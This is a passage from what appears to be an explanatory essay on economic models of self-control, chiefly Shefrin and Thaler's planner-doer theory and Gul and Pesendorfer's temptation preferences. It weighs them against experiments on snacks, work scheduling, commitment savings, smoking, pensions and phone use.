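| Guilt, used to divide the money equally | 50 | 50 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 10.61 |
| Guilt, used as well as possible | 20 | 80 | 2.24 | 8.94 | 11.18 |
| Costless binding rule | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

The planner would like to divide the money equally but doesn't use guilt to do so. Guilt halves the pleasure of whatever the first doer spends, so it is better to move most of the money to period 2, when the person can enjoy it in full. External autonomy, McIntosh's term for the best that a fully coherent person could do, is 14.14 here. Internal autonomy, the best that a person in conflict can do, is 11.18 if guilt is the only tool.

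A little guilt is worse than none in this example. With θ at 0.05, the first doer still spends all 100 but enjoys it only half as much. Guilt is worth using only if it brings first-period spending below 64.

The example also explains why someone would join a Christmas club. With the binding rule, the planner would need only 62.5 of income to reach a V of 11.18, so it would give up as much as 37.5 of the 100 to have the rule instead of relying on guilt. The interest a club member loses by December is tiny in comparison.

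It is less clear that the formal model explains broken plans. The planner knows exactly how the doers will respond to guilt, so it expects them to spend 20 and then 80, and they do. The person falls short of her ideal, but she expected to. For her to resolve on Sunday to save and then spend the money on Friday, the planner must also misjudge the doer. Suppose the planner sets θ to hold spending to 20, but the goods in the shop give twice the pleasure it expected, 2√c instead of √c. The doer then spends 80. Shefrin and Thaler's account of broken plans therefore needs some of the naivety that O'Donoghue and Rabin later described, as well as a conflict between two sets of preferences.

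Shefrin and Thaler's 1981 article keeps the working paper's planner and doers but differs somewhat in emphasis. *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the article's planner as maximising discounted lifetime utility, which is narrower than the working paper's V. The working paper solves for the choice of θ and leaves the joint choice of guilt and formal rules to a later paper. According to Shefrin, the article analyses when people rely on rules and when they rely on discretion, and gives habit a key role.

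### The bank and its loan officer

Shefrin and Thaler compare a person with a firm whose employees don't share its owner's aims. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as principal and the employee as agent. Their example is a small bank whose owner decides on loans himself. He runs each application through a credit-scoring program, which is a rule, and also uses his judgement in an interview with the applicant, which is discretion. If an interview costs him £20 of time and improves his decisions by £30 a loan, he should hold interviews.

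The bank's owner then hires an employee who judges applicants just as well as he does. But the employee doesn't keep the profits, and may become careless, lazy or dishonest. If interviews now improve decisions by only £10 a loan, the bank should drop them and rely on the score, even though the applicants and the interviewer's skill haven't changed. A person with a self-control problem is in the owner's position when she knows what she should do but can't get herself to do it.

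The bank also has options between these extremes, and people use similar methods on themselves. The bank could approve applicants whose estimated chance of default is below 4 per cent, refuse those above 6 per cent, and leave the rest to the employee. It could forbid him to lend to friends and relatives. Or it could leave him free to decide but change his incentives by rechecking a random sample of his loans or tying his salary to his department's profits.

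| Method | In the bank | In a person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion with changed incentives | The owner rechecks some of the loans | A drinker takes a drug that makes alcohol sickening |
| Partial rule | The employee decides only borderline cases | A household never borrows, or keeps the refrigerator empty |
| Pure rule | The score decides every loan | A worker joins a compulsory pension plan |

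The planner changes the doer's incentives by bringing a reward or penalty forward, because the doer ignores anything later. An academic agrees to speak at a conference so that failing to write the paper will soon embarrass him. Some college basketball players who had signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable as soon as they graduated, since a degree would otherwise bring them little until their playing careers ended.

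People can also do this without outside help. One doughnut has almost no effect on a dieter's weight, so if she decides about each doughnut separately, she will eat them all. The psychologist George Ainslie suggested that people make a "private side bet" that ties all these decisions together. If the dieter believes eating one doughnut will end her restraint for good, she will consider the weight gain from a lifetime of doughnuts when deciding whether to eat it. Shefrin and Thaler point out that this works only if restraint gets easier with practice and one lapse can easily destroy the habit. They think both are true of people, though they offer no evidence.

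Another method is to adopt a norm, such as treating saving as good in itself, so that putting money aside gives pleasure now. This is a familiar way to save, but it conflicts with Shefrin and Thaler's formal model, which assumes that the planner cannot make the doer both spend less and feel happier. If norms can do this, willpower need not always make the doer less happy.

A pure rule leaves θ at zero, so it doesn't reduce anyone's pleasure. Strotz mentioned that people don't bind themselves more often because they want to keep their options open. Shefrin and Thaler add that a pure rule usually requires someone else to enforce it. Paying a clinic to withhold food can be expensive, and it can be difficult to write a contract that allows for every legitimate exception. People also have easier alternatives, which Strotz may have overlooked.

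The most common alternative is a rule of thumb that a person enforces on herself. A ban on borrowing limits her consumption cₜ in period t to her income yₜ plus her accumulated savings Sₜ, so cₜ ≤ yₜ + Sₜ. If she also bans herself from drawing down savings, the limit is cₜ ≤ yₜ. A rule to save a fraction s of each pay packet means cₜ ≤ (1 − s)yₜ. Such rules could explain why some students refuse subsidised loans at 3 per cent even though they could profit by putting the money in a savings account.

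The planner-doer model could also explain passbook loans, in which a bank lends customers money against their own savings. A customer with £1,000 earning 5 per cent who borrows £1,000 at 7 per cent pays a net £20 a year to avoid withdrawing her own money. She may think this worth paying because the loan, unlike a withdrawal, comes with a repayment schedule.

A good rule of thumb is simple and has few exceptions, because a doer who has to work out whether a rule applies will probably decide that it doesn't. It should rarely change and should seem reasonable. It must also appeal to the doer in charge on the day the person adopts it, which is why some Christmas clubs offered a free gift for joining and the army has paid bonuses to recruits.

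This last requirement raises a difficulty. In the equations, the planner chooses a θ or a rule, but in the story the doer controls everything the person does, so it is hard to see how the planner could sign up for anything without the doer's consent. The difficulty is smallest for rules that start later, since they require no sacrifice from today's doer. For rules that apply today, Shefrin later answered that people follow some of them from habit, without making a fresh decision.

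### Seductive and addictive goods

Shefrin and Thaler call a good seductive if using guilt to consume less of it greatly reduces utility. It may be best to avoid such a good altogether. Some dieters, for example, refuse invitations to lavish dinners instead of going and trying to eat little. Odysseus plugged his crew's ears with wax so they wouldn't hear the Sirens. He couldn't tie them up as they tied him, because he needed them to row.

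So nobody has a single discount rate. The same woman may look patient when she buys books, impatient when she buys cake, and more impatient about cake when she is standing in a bakery. Shefrin explains that present bias comes from the marginal utility of consumption in the planner-doer model, but from the weights on different dates in models like Strotz's. How much self-control a person shows therefore depends on the tools she has and the temptations she meets.

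Shefrin and Thaler define an addictive good as one that becomes more seductive as a person consumes it. Becker and Murphy also assume that past use makes present use more attractive, but their addict weighs all the consequences himself. In the planner-doer model, today's doer gets the whole benefit of a cigarette, while later doers bear the damage to health and the extra effort of restraint. A planner who foresees this may want a pure rule, and Shefrin and Thaler suggest that this explains some of the public support for banning drugs. Stigler and Becker thought that an addict with accurate foresight was better off if nobody stopped him, whereas in the planner-doer model a person with equally accurate foresight might vote for a ban.

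Shefrin and Thaler conjecture that few people resist the temptation to try a cigarette, so most people who never became smokers disliked their first ones. They cite no evidence for this. If they are right, planners seldom succeed against a good that is tempting from the start.

Restraint can also become easier with practice, which is one reason to train children in it. In a footnote, Shefrin and Thaler mention the economist Tibor Scitovsky's suggestion that people are tempted to start eating when they aren't hungry and find it hard to stop once they have begun. By eating only at mealtimes, people can eat until they are full without having to decide all day whether to eat.

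### Two uses of Böhm-Bawerk

Stigler and Becker quoted Böhm-Bawerk on undervaluing the future to reject his theory, but Shefrin and Thaler quote him as evidence that people do undervalue it. He describes people who cannot refuse a favourite dish or a cigar that the doctor has forbidden, although they know it will do them more harm than the pleasure is worth. Shefrin and Thaler agree with his conclusion: "Of the fact then there is no doubt".

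In the passage Stigler and Becker quote, concern for future joys and sorrows declines "in proportion to the remoteness" of the future. But in a passage Shefrin and Thaler quote, Böhm-Bawerk says that the undervaluation of the future is "not at all graduated harmoniously". He attributes it to lack of imagination, the uncertainty of life and defects of will. When the cause is a defect of will, he thinks people may value a pleasure available right now much more than one that is not, but see little or no difference between two distant pleasures.

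People's plans break down when the weight they give to rewards drops suddenly after the present moment instead of declining steadily, and Stigler and Becker don't discuss this drop. Their method also has trouble explaining the cigar example. They would look for a hidden change in the cigar's price, but the smoker already knows the full price, including the damage to his health, and when calm he judges it too high. This is an anecdote, so it can't show how common such cases are.

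The two accounts partly agree. In the worked example, the planner has stable preferences and gives both periods equal weight, just as Stigler and Becker think a rational person should. Shefrin and Thaler disagree with the assumption that such a person always carries out her plans.

Shefrin and Thaler also discuss a survey by Mordecai Kurz, Robert Spiegelman and Richard West, who asked people in an income-support experiment in Denver what bonus they would want today instead of $100 in a year. The average answers implied annual discount rates of 36 to 122 per cent, depending on the question and the respondent. Most respondents thought they could borrow at 5 to 20 per cent. In standard theory, someone that impatient should keep borrowing until her discount rate falls to the interest rate, yet 81 per cent said they would not borrow $1,000 in cash even at the market rate.

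Kurz and his colleagues concluded that interviews exaggerate impatience, but Shefrin and Thaler think the answers may be accurate. They argue that a bonus is a special case outside the respondents' usual rules for self-control, while a ban on borrowing stops the same people from acting on their impatience elsewhere. The refusal to borrow fits this explanation well, but the questions were hypothetical, and people who exaggerated their impatience and were cautious about debt would have given much the same answers.

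### Temptation and mental accounts

Seven years after their first article, Shefrin and Thaler (1988) applied the model to saving over a lifetime in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*. They were revising economist Franco Modigliani's life-cycle theory, in which people spread spending smoothly over their lives and treat all their wealth as one sum. In *Unfinished business*, Shefrin (2020) says that the first version left out temptation and mental accounting, both of which matter for pensions and saving. Mental accounting means sorting money into categories and treating the categories differently.

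The 1988 model has three mental accounts: current income, current assets and future income. Households are most tempted to spend current income and least tempted to spend future income. If a household becomes £1,000 richer, Modigliani's theory predicts the same extra spending whether the money arrives in this month's pay, a savings account or a future pension. The 1988 model predicts the most extra spending when the money arrives in this month's pay and the least when it goes into the pension.

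In this version, Shefrin explains, the willpower a person needs depends on how much she leaves unspent in the account that is tempting her. Spending the whole balance takes no willpower, and each further cut in spending takes more than the last. People decide how much of their pay they can bear to save, and spend the rest. Some people may therefore spend all of a raise, regardless of its effect on their lifetime wealth.

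Invading a new account also carries an entry fee, a fixed psychological penalty. Once a person has incurred it, they might as well take a substantial amount. Shefrin's example is a credit card, which gives access to future income. People tend either to pay off the whole monthly balance or to leave much of it unpaid, but they don't deliberately borrow one dollar. Someone who finds willpower hard to exert may do better to cut up the card.

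One of the model's best-known predictions, which Shefrin and Thaler made in 1978, is that a compulsory pension would increase a person's total saving, because it delays consumption without any need for willpower. But this doesn't follow if guilt acts as a tax on each unit of consumption, as Thaler later described it in the Chicago Booth lecture. In the earlier example, the person restrained only by guilt saves 80. If a compulsory pension puts 30 of her income out of the first doer's reach, the planner does better to drop guilt entirely and let the first doer spend the other 70, since √70 + √30 is 13.84. She is better off, but her total saving falls from 80 to 30.

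The 1988 version yields the prediction more easily. Suppose the disutility of willpower is 0.001 times the square of the amount she leaves unspent, with everything else unchanged. When all 100 is available to spend, the planner's best choice is to spend about 77 and save 23. If a compulsory pension takes 20, she spends about 67 of the remaining 80 and voluntarily saves 13, so her total saving rises to 33. Half of the pension is new saving, because she needs less willpower to leave the remaining money alone.

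Standard theory makes no clear prediction to compare with this, as Shefrin and Thaler acknowledge, because pensions have tax advantages and people who cannot borrow may be unable to undo compulsory saving. The studies available in 1978 mostly found that people with pensions cut their other saving by little or nothing, but people who like to save may have chosen employers who offered pensions.

In 1988 Shefrin and Thaler also suggested that one could think of the planner as the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, and the doer as the limbic system, which is involved in emotion. None of the model's predictions about saving depends on this comparison.

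### Many goods

With only one consumption good, a person can go wrong only about when to spend, but with many goods she can also go wrong about what to buy. Shefrin and Thaler began a working paper on this problem in 1980, and it forms the core of *Unfinished business*. Shefrin presents the resulting theory, which includes temptation and mental accounts, as a behavioural alternative to the standard theory of the consumer.

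Separate accounts for food, rent and entertainment help a household control its spending, but they also distort what it buys. In Thaler's example, a family that goes on an expensive theatre outing early in the week is then less likely to eat out at the weekend, but might still go shopping. Suppose its entertainment account is empty and its clothing account has £60 left. It buys a £60 jacket, although a £60 dinner would have given it more pleasure. Stigler and Becker's household would have moved the money, because it compares the extra utility from every use of a pound. The family with mental accounts follows a rule that stops it from overspending on dinners but also leads it to make the worse purchase here.

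Shefrin supports his theory with evidence that only a small minority of consumers say they set budgets and follow them. This counts against standard theory as a description of how people think. It is weaker evidence against the theory as a description of what they buy, since people who never write a budget might still spend roughly as if they had one. The evidence may also be a problem for Shefrin's own theory, which requires many people who don't report budgeting to keep mental accounts without thinking of them as budgets.

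## Do people act as if they had to control themselves?

If a far-sighted planner has to restrain short-sighted doers, people should abandon sensible plans far more often than indulgent ones. Some should accept limits on their own later choices without being paid to. Money locked in a pension should also add to their total saving. Defenders of fixed tastes can reply to such evidence that something unexpected happened, that sticking to the plan had a hidden drawback, or that circumstances had changed. The strength of these replies depends on the details of each study.

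### Fruit next week, chocolate today

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. When the researchers came back, they denied knowing what anyone had picked and let everyone choose again.

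Of the 200 people, 99 chose fruit in advance. A week later, about 70 of those 99 took an unhealthy snack instead, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The researchers varied how hungry people were by approaching them either just after lunch or late in the afternoon.

| When they chose in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit in advance (of 50) | Fruit choosers who switched | Others who switched to fruit |
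|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% | 5% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 23 | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 28 | 69% | 0% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 37 | 62% | 8% |

Changed circumstances can't explain much of this. People in the top and bottom rows were about as hungry when they planned as when they ate, yet in the bottom row the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. Transaction costs can't explain it either, because switching was free in both directions.

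Uncertainty is a better reply, since nobody knows exactly what they will want to eat in a week. But people who are uncertain should not usually order the snack they are less likely to want. Suppose a consistent woman expects to want chocolate on 70 days out of 100 and fruit on the other 30. She should order fruit only if getting chocolate on a fruit day is more than twice as bad as getting fruit on a chocolate day. That preference is possible, but it seems odd.

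Present bias explains the switching, even though both snacks would arrive on the same day. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, a healthy snack brings 25 units of utility when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 each time. To a person who halves the value of everything in the future and chooses on the spot, the healthy snack is worth 125 and the unhealthy one 150. If the same person chooses a period in advance, all the benefits are halved, so the healthy snack is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100.

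The experiment also found that people can fail to predict their own wants, which could happen even to someone with no present bias. Among people who would receive their snack just after lunch, 37 of 50 ordered fruit if they had just eaten when they ordered, but only 28 of 50 did if they were hungry. How hungry someone is this afternoon should not affect what she will enjoy after lunch next week. Shefrin and Thaler's restaurant customer, who orders too much when he is hungry, makes a similar mistake over a shorter time.

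### Work and money

Most experiments on time preference have offered people money, which makes the results hard to interpret. Because people can borrow and save, a choice between $50 now and $55 next month may reflect only the interest rates they face. They may also doubt that the researcher will pay them next month.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore asked people to schedule work. They recruited 102 people from a pool of experimental subjects at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks and promised them $100 at the end. The tasks were copying lines of blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at various exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 saved them one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, with the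 work due that day, they divided the tasks again. A lottery then picked one decision from either week, and they had to do the work it specified.

Augenblick and colleagues analysed the 80 people who finished the study and whose answers varied with the exchange rate. In advance, they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but on the day they assigned 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. The researchers estimated β, the extra factor by which people discount everything in the future, at 0.89 for work. When the same people divided money between dates three weeks apart, β was 0.99, which was statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. People who were more present-biased about work were no more likely to be present-biased about money. Experiments that use only money may therefore reveal little about self-control.

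The bias about work is real but small. In the first section's example, a person with a β of 0.89 would wait for the larger reward as planned.

The experiment also dealt with some of the usual objections. Participants had to log on and do ten tasks of each kind every week, whatever they had chosen, so they couldn't avoid logging on by postponing work. They had also tried the tasks before making their plans. But they all started within three days of one another in February 2012, so a busy week on campus could have affected most of them at once. The averages for the two rounds combined imply that the gap between plan and revision fell from about 2.5 tasks to about 0.7 when participants repeated the exercise in weeks 4 and 5. The first round may have fallen in an unusually busy week, or people may have learned to make plans they would keep, as Plott's hypothesis about discovered preferences would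 suggest.

On the other hand, the design may have understated the bias. The lottery gave each decision made in week 2 only a 9 per cent chance of counting, and it is easier to choose not to put off work that you probably won't have to do. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

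Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles to see how far such results generalise. All the articles used Augenblick and colleagues' method, in which people divide a budget between two dates at several rates of exchange. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely. Many studies could not reject a β of 1, and those that did usually found present bias.

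The type of reward accounted for more of this variation than anything else, but the difference between money and other rewards shrank after Imai and colleagues corrected for selective reporting. They found that researchers had modestly over-reported present bias, which can happen if results showing no bias are less likely to be published. The contrast between work and money in the Berkeley experiment is therefore probably larger than the true difference. Imai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias, so a study that pays people "today" by evening post may miss much of it.

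Researchers disagree about how much unreliable payment and transaction costs distort the monetary results. Augenblick and colleagues cite several studies in which present bias over money almost disappeared, on average, once the experimenters carefully controlled for both problems. Imai and colleagues regard them as minor problems that many experiments have handled well. If Augenblick and colleagues are right, a defender of fixed tastes can dismiss much of the older monetary evidence, but not the evidence from snacks and Tetris.

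People may also put off work out of optimism, because they always expect to have more free time next week than they do. Matthew Gibson of Williams College and his co-authors tested this in an experiment with real work by showing participants information about their past choices. Someone who overestimates her free time has a reason to revise her plans when she sees her record. The results refuted the hypothesis that present bias is the only cause of broken plans, but were consistent with optimism. Optimism is a good reply for defenders of fixed tastes, because an optimist can have perfectly steady preferences. But they would have to give up the assumption of accurate foresight, on which Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction depends.

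### Choosing to be bound

Neither optimism nor a busy week gives anyone a reason to restrict her own choices. If anything, a student who has just had an unexpectedly busy week should want more flexibility next time.

Augenblick and colleagues used this to separate the explanations. In week 4, they let people choose whether the lottery would favour the plans they were about to make or the revisions they would make a week later. When the choice cost nothing, 47 of the 80 favoured their plans. When revising their plans in the first round, these 47 had moved an average of 3.6 tasks away from the present, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. The journal version, *Working over Time*, also presents this link between present bias and demand for commitment as a main finding. The link counts against the busy-week explanation, and it would not appear if people had chosen at random.

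Hardly anyone would pay for commitment, though. When it cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 per cent chose commitment. But commitment would have solved only a small problem. The people who wanted it were postponing about three minutes' work by a week, and paying 25 cents to do that work sooner amounts to $5 an hour. Someone with a self-control problem might reasonably decline to pay that much.

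Larger stakes give a better test. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some of its current and former customers a new savings account. It paid no extra interest, and customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. A steady discounter would have no use for such an account, but 202 of the 710 customers who received the offer, or 28 per cent, opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group. The comparison includes customers who declined the offer, so the result doesn't come from comparing keen savers with everyone else.

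People might want a locked account for reasons other than self-control. A woman whose relatives often ask her for money can use one so that she can truthfully say she has none available. The lock then restrains her relatives, and her own preferences can be steady. Ashraf and her co-authors found that women who seemed present-biased in a survey were more likely to open the account, which supports the self-control explanation. But the survey asked about hypothetical sums. According to Augenblick and colleagues, about 47 per cent of respondents gave inconsistent answers, and about 60 per cent of the inconsistencies were in the direction of present bias. The rest, nearly a fifth of all respondents, seemed more impatient about the distant future than about the present, so some of the answers were probably careless.

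The same bank took part in a trial with 2,000 smokers, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers who received the offer could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Of those offered the deal, 11 per cent signed up. The offer raised the share of people who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

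The behaviour of the people who signed up, like that of the smokers who tore up dollar bills, is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's theory, because a deposit doesn't make quitting less unpleasant. The 89 per cent who refused may still have had self-control problems, since people who don't foresee their own lapses see no need to bind themselves.

High take-up can also mislead. Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered members of an American gym contracts that would cost them money if they failed to go often enough. Many accepted, and the contracts made them exercise more. But about half of those who accepted also took a contract that penalised them for going too often, and it is hard to see why a planner would want both. The researchers concluded that people were often unsure what the contracts were worth to them, and that mistaken beliefs about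 their own self-control also affected their choices. People who measured as more time-inconsistent were hardly more likely to want a contract, and information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand.

This is a problem for both accounts, because it makes taking a commitment contract weak evidence of a self-control problem unless other evidence supports that reading. The gym experiment had 1,248 participants, so it deserves more weight than the link Augenblick and colleagues found among 80. But the people in the smaller study had already shown that they tended to postpone the same work they later chose to bind themselves to do, and a confused person's choice would not reliably follow that tendency. The smoking trial is less vulnerable than either, since it also showed that the offer changed what people did a year later.

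If people need rules, they should also do better when someone else sets suitable ones. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by the researchers were especially effective against procrastination. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated one of their experiments in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. This undermines a popular example of external rules helping people, though a deadline is a mild rule compared with a locked account or a deposit that a smoker loses by smoking.

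### Pensions and passive savers

Saving for old age matters much more than snacks or Tetris. When Shefrin and Thaler made their prediction about compulsory pensions in 1978, the evidence came mainly from surveys comparing workers with and without pensions.

Phillip Cagan studied members of Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, in 1965. He measured saving as the change in each family's net worth over a year. Surprisingly, families with pensions also saved more in other ways. Cagan thought that belonging to a pension plan made people more aware of their need for money in retirement. Alicia Munnell reanalysed his data in 1974. She measured saving differently, used income after tax and kept only the more reliable responses, and the extra saving disappeared. Other savings were lower by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of income among people with pensions, a difference too small to distinguish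 from zero. Among people aged 55 to 65 the difference was 2 to 3 per cent of income, but that estimate was also imprecise.

Shefrin and Thaler thought these results supported their view. They suggested that older workers find it easier to save because retirement is close, much as dieting is easier when bathing-suit weather is near. A later study by Munnell, which covered only men over 45, found larger offsets. Shefrin and Thaler distrusted it, partly because it estimated that in one period other saving fell by three times the average pension contribution.

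People choose their employers, which is a problem for all these comparisons. A keen saver, for example, might put aside 15 per cent of her income without a pension, and a reluctant saver 5 per cent. The keen saver takes a job with a pension that saves 10 per cent for her, and she cuts her other saving to 5 per cent. The reluctant saver takes a job without a pension. A survey would find that both put 5 per cent into other savings, so the pension would appear to be entirely new saving, even though it added nothing to what the keen saver puts aside. Shefrin and Thaler acknowledged the problem and knew of nobody who had dealt with it directly.

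Thaler later helped design a pension plan around the idea that people are more willing to save in the future than now. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), he and Shlomo Benartzi describe a manufacturing company where many employees had told a financial adviser that they couldn't afford to save more. The adviser then invited them to agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. They could leave the plan at any time. Of the employees offered the plan, 78 per cent joined, and 80 per cent of those were still in it after four pay rises. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 per cent of pay to 13.6 per cent in 40 months.

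A planner would want this, because the sacrifice starts later and the money comes out of a pay rise before the doer gets used to spending it. But the company did not assign employees to the plan at random, so it is unclear how much some of them would have raised their saving anyway. Someone with a self-control problem could also have left the plan and spent the money. Few employees left, but they may just not have bothered. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that status-quo bias was an important motivation for Thaler's work on pensions. People who feel losses more strongly than gains tend to keep their existing arrangements, even without any conflict between a planner and a doer.

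Chetty, Friedman, Leth-Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, had much better data, with 41 million observations covering the population of Denmark, and could follow the same people as they changed jobs. When someone moved to an employer that automatically paid more into a pension, most of the extra contribution was new saving. Because they compared each person's saving before and after the move, this result is much harder to attribute to keen savers choosing generous employers. Each dollar the government spent on tax subsidies, however, raised total saving by only about one cent, because those who responded mostly moved money from other accounts. The researchers classified about 85 per cent of people as passive savers, who ignored the subsidies but let automatic contributions accumulate.

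Stigler and Becker can explain some passivity by the cost of making decisions, but a pension involves large amounts of money over many years. The Danish results therefore count against the idea that households plan carefully over their whole lives. It is less clear that they support Shefrin and Thaler, because a person who never looks at her pension statement isn't struggling to control herself, even though she saves more when someone else saves for her.

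The long-run effects of automatic saving are also smaller than many economists had thought. Choi, Laibson, Cammarota and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American workplace pension plans. Earlier studies had usually measured how many people were contributing soon after automatic enrolment. Over a longer period, many people leave their jobs, often before they are entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Others opt out of automatic increases in their saving rate. After accounting for all this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6 per cent of income and automatic increases raised it by another 0.3 per cent.

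The withdrawals are roughly what the planner-doer model predicts when a job change suddenly gives the doer access to protected money. But a consistent person might also make them if she lost her job and needed to pay rent. Knowing whether people spent the money on emergencies or on things they later regretted would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Phones, habits and limits

Most of these studies test for self-control problems but not for the effects of past consumption. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2022) measured both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use.

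The researchers tested for habit formation by paying some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media, web browsing and YouTube over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Stigler and Becker could explain this as a loss of consumption capital, which would take time to rebuild.

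The experiment also tested foresight, because participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who looked ahead should have started cutting down at once, like Becker and Murphy's smoker before a tax rise. Participants showed little sign of doing so, and the researchers concluded that people were largely inattentive to how their habits formed. So phone use seems to depend on past use, as the fixed-taste account suggests, but without the planning that Becker and Murphy added to that account. The mothers, by contrast, did smoke less after states announced a tax rise, perhaps because everyone knows that cigarettes are addictive.

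Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, with changes taking effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but they reduced their use of the apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. A consistent user might like a limit to remind her how long she has been scrolling, but it is harder to see why she would want one she couldn't change until the next day, since it might stop her when she had a good reason to continue. Participants also tended to use their phones more than they had predicted, which suggests they were only partly aware of the problem.

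Allcott and his co-authors used a model with both habit formation and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate is about twice the reduction that people achieved by setting their own limits, so it relies on the model's assumptions about how people would behave without self-control problems.

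## Are there two selves, or one set of preferences that includes temptation?

A woman with one stable set of preferences might limit her own phone use if she cares about which options she has as well as which one she chooses. The same limit can make her look like two people, one who makes the rule and one who has to live with it. Economists have developed a theory of a person with such preferences, and they have found that much of it can be rewritten in terms of a planner and a doer, so the difference between one self and two is smaller than it first appears.

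### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who chooses a menu, or set of options, in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. For example, she might choose between a café that serves only salad and one that serves salad and cake. In standard consumer theory, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it, but Gul and Pesendorfer allow her to prefer the café without cake.

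They limit this preference with a condition called set betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, a menu combining the two must be no better than A and no worse than B. The idea is that an option she doesn't take can hurt her by tempting her but cannot help her, and that only the most tempting option matters.

They also adapt three conditions from the ordinary theory of choice under risk. She can rank all menus without going round in circles, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged. The last of these is called independence. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person meets all four conditions exactly when there are two functions, u and v, such that the value of a menu A is

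U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u is what an option is worth to her when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she takes the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she takes.

Suppose u is 4 for salad and 1 for cake, while v is 0 for salad and 2 for cake. If both are on the menu, u + v is 4 for salad and 3 for cake, so she eats the salad. The temptation of the cake subtracts 2, so the menu is worth 4 − 2 = 2. If cake is more tempting, with a v of 4, its u + v is 5, so she eats the cake and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

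| Menu | Value when v(cake) = 2 | Value when v(cake) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 4 |
| Salad and cake | 2 (she eats salad) | 1 (she eats cake) |
| Cake only | 1 | 1 |

In the first case she would give up as much as 2 units to have the cake taken off the menu, even though she would eat salad either way. This is the main difference from Strotz's theory and from present bias, in which removing an option has value only to someone who expects to take it. Gul and Pesendorfer treat that person as a limiting case, for whom resisting is always too hard. She always eats the most tempting thing on the menu, so the menu with both is worth 1 to her even when v(cake) is 2.

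An economist can infer both functions from her choices among menus. Menus with a single option reveal u. To find v, the economist measures how much adding an option she would resist lowers a menu's value. If adding a biscuit to the salad menu lowers its value from 4 to 3, the biscuit's v is 1, although she never eats one.

Her preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. When v(cake) is 4, she would order salad if she had to order in the morning, yet she takes the cake at noon. Read and van Leeuwen's office workers similarly asked for fruit and then took chocolate. But at noon she still thinks salad with no cake in sight would be best, though that option is gone. She is now comparing salad eaten while resisting cake, worth 0, with cake, worth 1, and she would have ranked those two the same way in the morning.

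### How much this helps fixed tastes

Such a person could fit Stigler and Becker's theory. Her tastes are stable, and one could say that the cake on the counter raises the cost of eating salad by 2, which is the kind of hidden price they told economists to look for. But they would have to accept an unfamiliar kind of taste, because their household cares about what it produces and consumes and loses nothing from an option it turns down.

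Gul and Pesendorfer assume set betweenness and independence, both of which can turn out to be false. Their model therefore does more than put an awkward fact inside the utility function, as one can do with a person's history.

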